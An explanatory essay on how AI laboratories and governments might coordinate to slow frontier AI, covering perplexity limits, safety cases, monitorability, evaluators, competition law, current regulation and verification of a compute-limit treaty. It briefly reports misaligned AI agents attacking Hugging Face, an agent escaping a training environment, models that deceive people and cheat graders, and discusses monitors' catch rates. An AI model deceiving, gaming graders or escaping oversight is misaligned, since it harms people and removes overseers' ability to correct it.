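People found it easiest to give up technologies that promised little money or power. AI promises a great deal of both, so the restraint on cloning is not very reassuring. Missile defence is a better precedent. The two superpowers distrusted each other deeply, yet each thought it would be worse off if both built large defences, because the other would respond with more missiles. Each could also check from space that the other was not building such defences. By contrast, the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

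The list may overstate how well restraint has worked, because some of these technologies might have failed without any rules. But people tend to forget technologies that nobody developed, so the list may also omit some successes.

The development of the first atomic bombs is the most discouraging case, and perhaps the closest parallel to a race for superintelligence. The US began its programme largely because scientists feared that Germany would get there first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The work continued, and only one leading scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience. In 1946 the US proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later.

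## What the laboratories would have to do, and what binds them now

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs worked for governments. Private companies train the leading AI models, so a few executives could in principle agree to slow down without waiting for a treaty. For each company to rely on the others, their agreement would need:

1. a measure of capability that works for every laboratory's models;
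2. a limit on that measure;
3. evidence of safety before anyone goes past the limit;
4. outside evaluators with enough access to check the evidence;
5. security good enough that a thief cannot carry on with a model its developer has held back;
6. a lawful way for competitors to agree to all this.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI has made the most detailed proposal for a measure and a limit. It first appeared on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and specify what they would have to achieve before exceeding it, which might include a successor to the software that now reads models' chains of thought. He also wants them to agree on how to evaluate models of this strength, and to look for flaws in the safety case for each model before anyone uses it.

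Like Christiano, Pachocki thinks the recent surge of AI results in mathematics could be repeated in AI research. At OpenAI, the surge in mathematics began suddenly with an upgrade to a better model. A surge in AI research could reach pre-training as soon as 2027. AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts it would help fast enough to make full-speed development safe.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's call for limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as people's abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check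 that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

### What perplexity measures

Both versions would use a measure called perplexity. Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities *p* that it gave to the *N* tokens that really did come next:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*), with *n* = *N*

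Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model assigns to the right token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/10 scores 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. A model that alternates between 1/2 and 1/50 also scores 10, because 1/2 × 1/50 = (1/10)². Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which would be about 2.3 for the model that scores 10 and 0 for a perfect model. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft has since tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same text, with OpenAI's permission. The table converts some of the published figures, assuming natural logarithms. The typical probability is the geometric mean.

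| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What the company says about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% | Close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Unnamed OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
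| Pachocki's next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that he cannot predict |

Pachocki singles out the last range because he expects important new abilities there, but he does not propose it as a limit. He admits that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at the earlier scores, so a limit of 0.70 would be a guess about which abilities lie beyond it.

Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on perplexity would remain effective as training became more efficient, because it applies to the result of training, however little compute a developer used to reach it. According to Zvi, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity prefers perplexity to compute for roughly this reason. Developers can also measure perplexity during training and stop the run before it crosses the limit. But inspectors would need access to a model to measure its perplexity,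 whereas they can count chips without that access.

### Why perplexity may be a poor yardstick

Companies divide text into tokens in different ways, which changes a model's log-perplexity score. Suppose a model assigns a passage a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰. If the passage is divided into 250 tokens, the model's score is 200/250, or 0.8. Another model that assigns the same probability but divides the passage into 200 tokens scores 1.0. That difference is about as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and the models that OpenAI credits with transformative abilities in cybersecurity. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests dividing by the number of bytes instead, which would give both models the same score.

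The companies would also have to agree on which text to test their models on. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI uses a snapshot of its own code. Pachocki concedes that this is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. A developer might stay within a limit on this test by training on less code, while its model improved at biology or persuasion. Sharing the test text with every laboratory would make scores comparable, but any company that let the text slip into its training data would get a better score without having a better model.

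A more serious problem is that perplexity covers only pre-training. It misses the gains from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, and from letting a model reason before it answers. Zvi notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, although it was far more capable. If governments had set a limit just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025. A limit could also make matters worse by encouraging companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to cheat their graders.

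Low perplexity does not guarantee correct answers either, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model can get a better score than a more accurate one. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first model gets nine right, giving the correct answer a probability of 60% on those nine and 40% on the other. The second gets eight right, giving the correct answer a probability of 90% on those eight and 30% on the other two. The second model is less accurate but scores better, with a perplexity of 1.38 compared with 1.74 for the first.

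In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) objects to putting intelligence on a single scale. He compares such a scale to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard, so equal steps do not mean equal increases in hardness. Pachocki similarly expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the best possible score.

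However, a limit does not require a scale with equal steps. A jeweller could refuse to stock anything softer than topaz without knowing how much softer it was. Brock's objection is a stronger argument against Altman and Brockman's idea of limiting superintelligence relative to people, because there is no sensible human perplexity score to compare a model's with. People are already worse than quite small language models at guessing the next token, and nobody concludes that those models are more intelligent.

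Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements, which would help with some of these problems. Perplexity seems most useful for tracking successive models from one company, where the text and the tokens stay the same. It could show that a laboratory's pre-training was improving unusually fast, even if it could not show which laboratory was ahead.

### Evidence before each step

Letting companies pass a limit once they have shown that doing so is safe requires some agreement on what evidence is enough. Engineers in other dangerous industries write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case to a regulator for each installation.

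A laboratory could argue that its model is too weak to do great harm, that the model has no inclination to, or that people would notice and stop any attempt. The argument from weakness will fail as models get stronger, and nobody can yet read a model's aims reliably enough to show that it has no inclination to do harm. OpenAI therefore wants the first threshold to depend on how well people can monitor a model.

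A usable standard would need numbers. Suppose a company runs a million agents a day, one in 100,000 of them attempts something seriously harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of those attempts. One attempt a day still gets through, or one every ten days if the monitor catches 99%. OpenAI has not said what rate it would accept, and it expects applying any standard to take some judgement.

Its researchers have at least worked on how to measure monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three kinds of test. In the first, testers change something about a task and check whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the change affected the model's behavior. The others check whether the monitor can tell how the model reached its answer, and whether it can identify some property of the result, such as a hidden fault. All three work best when the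 testers already know what the monitor should find. They would not know this if a model were hiding something they had not thought of.

A strict version of this threshold might already rule out some models on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The company would presumably reply that the remaining safeguards were good enough for a model of that strength. An outside judge might have disagreed, so the threshold's effect depends heavily on who applies it.

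### Amodei's plan and the embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, with access similar to employees'. They would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. This is the first of his three steps. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

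The plan would slow development without stopping it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Now that models do deceive people and attack computers, he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Without that time, he fears that in six to twelve months a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

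Some of the companies' staff supported the idea before he wrote. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Constantin counts among the forerunners of OpenAI's proposal. Researchers who want to slow down could make a slowdown easier for their employers, and leaders who ignored them might lose people who are hard to replace.

Executives who endorse pacing mean different things by it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers but do little about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

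Evaluators could detect this. They can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", a phrase quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. For example, METR's work at Anthropic revealed that the company's public risk report had understated its acceleration.

Anthropic could still decide what the public learned, and it redacted much of METR's best evidence. OpenAI has promised to match Anthropic's commitment, which would go well beyond the narrow inquiry OpenAI allowed METR after the Hugging Face attack. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators an employee's full access, because both have trade secrets to protect and access is expensive and inconvenient to arrange.

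Trade secrets are a reasonable concern, because an evaluator who moves between rival laboratories could unintentionally carry an idea from one to another. Separate teams for each company would reduce that risk. Long bans on working for a competitor would too, but the bans would make it harder to recruit people who understand the work.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank supervisors work for the state, which can fine a bank or restrict its business. An evaluator who is a laboratory's guest can only report what is wrong, and perhaps only to the laboratory. Even legal powers are not always enough. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023. Evaluators would need a board, a regulator or the other companies in the agreement to act on their findings.

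In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should set the terms at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and accepts that Amodei may be sincere. But he points out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Amodei partly concedes the point, writing in a passage Zvi discusses that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

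### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Even companies that trusted one another might not be allowed to make such an agreement. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The main obstacle in the US is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two laboratories agreed not to release better models for six months, their customers could argue that the agreement had denied them a better product.

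Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. American engineers once had a professional code that barred them from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, because Congress had chosen competition and the engineers could not escape the law by claiming that competition was harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back devices that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. The laboratories would be delaying a danger rather than a safety improvement, but courts might find it hard to tell the two apart when a new model can both design drugs and break into computers.

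Under competition law, each company may slow down on its own, publish its scores, or adopt a safety standard that restricts competition no more than necessary. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would bind them all. Agreeing on release dates, a maximum capability or how much compute to use would slow AI most directly, but is legally riskier.

Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can already sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and give participants a legal defence against competition claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies cooperate on medical supplies. No one has tested whether it could cover an agreement to slow AI development, and it would be used that way only if an administration wanted a slowdown.

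### What companies have given up so far

OpenAI has gone furthest in restraining itself. In September 2026, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It says the pause came at "a real competitive cost", without giving a figure, and that it did not know whether other laboratories were applying similar standards. The pause shows that a leading company can stop after a serious incident. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that autumn, so the pause was too short to show whether a company would hold back while a rival overtook it.

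Publishing the perplexity scores also had a drawback for OpenAI, because competitors can use them to judge how far its pre-training has advanced. Microsoft did the same within days. Anthropic had not done so by early December, and Zvi thinks American securities law may be part of the reason. The company had just sold shares to the public, its quiet period ran until 14 December, and investors could sue over a figure missing from the original filing. If he is right, a rule meant to protect shareholders is delaying a safety measure, but only by a few weeks.

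Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to stronger safeguards as its models reach certain levels of capability or risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause alone if its safeguards fell behind. That is roughly what the two-developer game would predict of a company that sees less benefit in holding back while its rivals race. The main weakness of these frameworks, as the change shows, is that a company can rewrite its own when keeping to it becomes burdensome.

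Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But he names no test result that would convince him, and Zvi doubts that he would notice in time. According to Zvi, the company also states in its stock-market filing that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers write such sentences to prevent lawsuits, so this one does not prove that the call was insincere, but it does mean that investors should not expect Anthropic to slow down just because Amodei thinks the industry should.

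Meta has doubted that the industry needs to slow down together. A limit on only the two or three leading companies might still gain time, since others would need months to catch up. But Meta would have little reason to stop there, and developers who publish their models' weights might not accept a limit either. The leaders could then hold back only until another developer reached the limit.

### What the rules require today

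On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the rest. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

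The Accord covers training as well as release, which matters because the Hugging Face attack involved models being tested. However, it sets no limit on capability and creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord also cannot protect the companies from competition law, since an accord does not override a statute.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 30 times the computation used to train GPT-3, poses a systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing models, fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and requiring them to restrict or withdraw a model. These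 powers mostly apply once a company offers a model in Europe. An American laboratory that kept its best model for its own research would largely escape them, even though the danger may grow fastest in automated research.

In the US, states have acted before Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI. California's has been in force since January 2026 and places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They may not punish staff who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on training. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives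 developers 72 hours to report an incident.

California's law makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company choose what to promise. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy the law that is separate from the policy it actually uses. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need to play a larger part.

| What joint action needs | White House Accord | EU AI Act | California and New York laws |
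|---|---|---|---|
| A shared measure of capability | Companies will discuss standards | Training compute, as a first test | Training compute |
| A limit tied to it | No | No, but the Commission can act against a risky model | No |
| Evidence before each step | Internal controls and audits, with no required result | Risk assessment, with no agreed standard of proof | A framework that the company writes |
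| Outside evaluators with real access | An independent auditor, with unspecified access | The Commission can test models and demand documents | Not required |
| Security against theft | Not among the four layers | Required, at no fixed level | The company describes its own |
| A lawful way to agree on a slowdown | No | No | No |

The rules mainly make companies assess risks and report incidents, and do very little to make any of them stop. The EU's power to have a model withdrawn comes closest to doing so, but its effect on an American company would depend on whether the company valued its European customers more than the model. The Commission also has no agreed threshold for using this power.

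### What Congress could add

Amodei asked for binding American rules before he called for a slower pace. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he listed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing frontier development more generally. The speed limits would go beyond anything in the table, because they would restrict what a laboratory does with a model before releasing it.

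He also thinks states should usually be free to pass stricter laws, and that a company that obeys the federal rules should still be liable if its carelessness causes harm. Zvi supports both positions but doubts the reporting and testing requirements would achieve much as they stand. A company could evade them by writing a long report that revealed nothing, or by running tests it knew its model would pass. Independent audits would make this harder if the auditors could choose the tests and the law specified what happened after a failure.

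The Congress elected in November 2026 is more likely to act than the last one. Wiblin reports that Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of the 435 in the House. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills require. They would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump, who opposes binding rules on AI. Wiblin expects reaching 60 votes to be achievable, but overriding a veto to be very hard without weakening the rules until they do little.

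Some narrower measures might pass anyway. Wiblin thinks both parties would support making companies secure their model weights before they train anything more powerful. That would meet the requirement that the existing rules leave vaguest. He sees signs of similar support for protecting whistleblowers and for reporting incidents to Congress. Members could also attach money for a federal AI regulator to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

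Congressional committees can question companies under oath without new legislation. Wiblin would ask which models they are training, how much compute they are using, and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. This would give Congress less access than an evaluator has, but a laboratory could not redact its answers as freely as Anthropic redacted METR's report, and lying to Congress is a crime.

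Wiblin doubts that any of this will slow the race enough. He guesses that Trump would change his mind, or Congress would override him, only after another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. He wants people to draft good legislation now, because in the days after such an incident the public may be furious and most legislators involved will know little about AI.

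## What governments would have to agree on and how it could be checked

An act of Congress binds American laboratories but not Chinese ones. To restrain both, governments would have to agree on what to forbid, when to lift the ban and who would enforce it. Each government would also need a way to catch the others cheating.

### What the proposals would forbid

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, is the shortest proposal. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can keep it safe and under control. It does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or who would enforce the ban.

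*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to ban superintelligent AI now instead of waiting for another warning. Andrea Miotti runs the campaign group ControlAI. *A Narrow Path*, a plan he co-wrote in 2024, would keep the ban in place for 20 years. An article in the magazine Persuasion argues that export controls and pre-release testing fall far short, because a superintelligence could overpower a country's national security institutions.

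A ban on superintelligence is hard to apply because nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce one. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written at MIRI, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one could safely test for that ability, so the draft forbids training above a fixed amount of compute and treats any unauthorised run beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

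In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed building the ban into the chips. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes how, for perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could run existing models but would lack some of the operations that training needs.

Governments would have less reason to watch inference-only chips, which cannot train models, but they would still have to find and monitor the training chips already in use until those wore out. Reinforcement learning could be a loophole, because much of its computation goes into having a model attempt tasks, which is inference. A developer could do that part on inference-only chips and the rest on a small stock of old training chips. Chips that ran only approved models, an option the researchers mention, would close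 this loophole.

| Proposal | What it forbids | When the ban would lift | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not stated |
| Miotti | Developing superintelligence | After 20 years, in his 2024 plan | Governments |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above a compute limit, and research that would undermine the limit | When alignment research has succeeded for years and experts agree that its methods work, among other conditions | A council of the US and China |
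| Inference-only chips | Making chips that can train new models | After about ten years | Governments, through the few chip makers |

Two law professors, Martin and Kelly, would regulate how laboratories work. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain how leading models are developed and released in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Auditors can check whether a laboratory followed a procedure more easily than they can judge what its next model will be able to do. But a laboratory could follow every step and still train a dangerous model, so the rules would probably need to set a point at which work has to stop.

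Governments could also prepare for a ban without agreeing to one. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses the name "Off Switch" for the laws, institutions and equipment that would let governments halt dangerous AI work. A leader who doubts the danger could support this as insurance. However, leaders might argue about whether to use the switch until it was too late. Each country would also have to stay in charge of its own chips, since neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other shut down its data centres.

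### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets low limits on training. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 and a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Further training of an existing model could use no more than 10²³ FLOP. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Some work, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, could get exemptions. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 each trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

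Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as guesses. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit below the level at which they expected danger, partly to leave a margin for falling compute needs, though that margin has shrunk since they wrote.

The US and China would run the agreement through a two-member council that other countries could join later. The US and China would each have a veto. In an emergency, a technical body could lower a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The veto makes the agreement easier to sign, because neither power could impose anything on the other. But if either power kept refusing to lower a limit as compute needs fell, the limit would become outdated and the agreement could fail even if everyone complied with it.

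The form of the limit would also determine who gained from it. A single ceiling for every country would favour the one that is behind, and Scher and colleagues accept that their draft would give up the American lead. Freezing each country's stock of chips would preserve that lead, leaving the US with about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. The naval powers faced a similar choice in 1922, when they fixed the battleship tonnage of Britain, the US and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented the smaller share, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.

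Members would use export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed outside the agreement or broke it. If those measures failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project by other means, which would bring back the risks of sabotage between nuclear powers.

### Why a few chips can go unwatched

Inspectors could not watch every chip in the world, so the draft exempts clusters with no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Larger clusters would have to move to declared sites.

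An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second but might perform only around 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones during training. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years, to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand would take about 29 days. The table gives the times for other clusters and limits, and includes 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a much larger run.

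| H100 chips | 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | 10²³ FLOP (limit for existing models) | 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for new models) | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Small clusters are tolerable mainly because they are slow. If the compute needed for a given model falls to a third in a year, a developer who waits a year could do the five-year job on the same 16 chips in about 20 months. The limit on unmonitored clusters would therefore have to fall too.

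The draft's weakest point is the further training of existing models. Anyone can download a strong open model, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it past the draft's limit for existing models in six months. Scher and colleagues also estimate that 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in around a week, which assumes that they run at nearly their full rated speed. At that speed, they would pass the limit for existing models in about ten weeks and the limit for new ones in two years. Negotiators would be wise to use the faster figures, since a government that cheats may have very good engineers.

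Someone could also connect many small clusters. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, a small sum for a state. If training over the internet were as efficient as training in one building, these clusters would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. To make this harder, the draft limits the total memory of an unwatched cluster and counts chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. The second rule helps only if somebody notices that the chips are working together.

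### From the factory to the data centre

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a safety pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

Verification would begin at the few factories that produce advanced chips, where inspectors would record each chip's serial number and follow it to its buyer. Under the MIRI draft, owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and get approval for the transfer. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, because otherwise an owner could falsely claim that a fire had destroyed the chips and keep them.

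Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, whose disputed status would complicate a treaty with China. Nuclear inspections show how a treaty could handle this. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the US and the International Atomic Energy Agency. China's own chip factories would also need inspectors. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that China is buying few of the Nvidia chips it can get and is trying to build its own industry, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks is probably many years behind.

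The second step is to gather the larger clusters at declared sites. Governments would have 120 days to move them, and would then update a register of the chips at least every 90 days. Inspectors could compare the register with the factory records. Suppose the records show that a country received 500,000 chips, but it declares only 480,000 and can prove that 15,000 were destroyed. It would have to account for the other 5,000, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under six days.

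The comparison would miss chips that left the factory before the records began, if their owners hid them or their buyers smuggled them. It would also be too slow to work alone, because a thousand chips that disappeared just after one update could finish three forbidden runs before the next. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty, so they visit most often where a state would need the least time to turn its material into a bomb. For AI, the corresponding times are so short that declared sites would need continuous monitoring.

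### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors have to tell whether the chips at a declared site are doing permitted or forbidden work. A device that measures traffic on the cables between the chips could help, because chips usually exchange far more data during large-scale training than during inference. But an operator might disguise the traffic or develop a way to train with less of it.

Repeating some of the work would be a stricter check. The operator would keep a sealed log of everything the chips computed. Inspectors would choose pieces at random, run them again on a machine that both sides trusted, and compare the results. If 1% of the log were false and inspectors repeated 300 pieces, they would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of finding at least one false piece. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% of the work is what 1,000 chips can do. A hidden run of that size would take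 about a month to reach the limit, so inspectors would have that long to make the 300 checks.

Chips can round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody could hide forbidden work behind these differences. An operator might also leave work out of the log. Sensors that measured the site's electricity use could expose this, for example if the logged work accounted for only 90% of the electricity.

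*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes these methods among its six layers of verification. Some layers rely on features of the chips, some on separate devices and others on people. Using several would make cheating harder, but only at sites that inspectors knew about. A hidden cluster of smuggled chips would avoid the register, the cable monitors and the log checks.

Checking a rival's work could also expose secrets such as model weights and customers' questions. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, considers privacy-preserving computation, which could let inspectors check an operator's compliance with a rule without seeing the model. The report recommends more research now, because it could reduce the costs and security worries that would otherwise put governments off an agreement. Each country would also have to be sure that the other had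 not tampered with the equipment.

Inspectors would also have to visit the sites to check that nobody had moved the sensors or installed extra machines. The MIRI draft suggests they should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. An operator could erase a log in that time, but would struggle to remove 10,000 chips along with their cables and cooling.

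The draft's most intrusive checks apply to training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The operator would have to provide all of its code and data for review, and then an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not leave with any storage devices, but they could memorise a few lines of code, which can be enough to reveal a research secret. Companies would probably resist these inspections more than any other part of the draft.

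### Looking for hidden sites and secret research

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of a site that another member has not declared, but none ever has. A request is a public accusation, and a member that accuses wrongly looks foolish and may reveal how it gathers intelligence. A right to inspect hidden data centres might therefore go unused unless the treaty made such inspections routine.

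Researchers are another source of evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the most advanced AI research. Inspectors could interview them regularly and ask why someone had stopped publishing or moved to a military institute. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing articles on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin about it.

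Large secret projects also employ many people who might talk. If each of 500 employees had a 0.5% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. But this calculation can be badly misleading in a police state, where fear of the same government can keep them all silent, including those who know most. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for more than 15 years before a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989.

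Tracking researchers is uncomfortable in a free country too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers in their draft, but reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a much greater danger to freedom. This will satisfy only people who think superintelligence will probably arrive soon. For others, it matters more that the rules would at first affect large data centres and a small group of specialists, and would become more intrusive as smaller clusters became dangerous.

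Intelligence services would look for anything that inspectors could not see. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so a site with 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites could see its substations and cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips would need only about as much power as a hospital and could be hidden inside one. Spies would more likely find it through purchases, intercepted messages or an informant.

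Governments have found secret sites before, though not always quickly. Iran began building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow in about 2006, and the American, British and French governments exposed it in 2009. A three-year delay would be too long to stop a site with 1,000 chips from finishing a 10²⁴ FLOP training run. It might be acceptable if a dangerous model needed 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the same site eight years. Verification therefore has the best chance of working while dangerous models still need far more compute than the treaty allows.

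| Step | What a rival would learn | Does it exist yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow new chips | How fast the other side is adding computing power | Export licences and company records exist, but no shared register |
| Gather chips at declared sites | Where the main data centres are, and so what to attack in a war | Most chips are already in large data centres, but rivals do not declare them to each other |
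| Check what they run | Possibly models, data and customers' questions | Only as prototypes |
| Inspect | Layouts, code and perhaps nearby military secrets | For nuclear and chemical sites, but not for AI |
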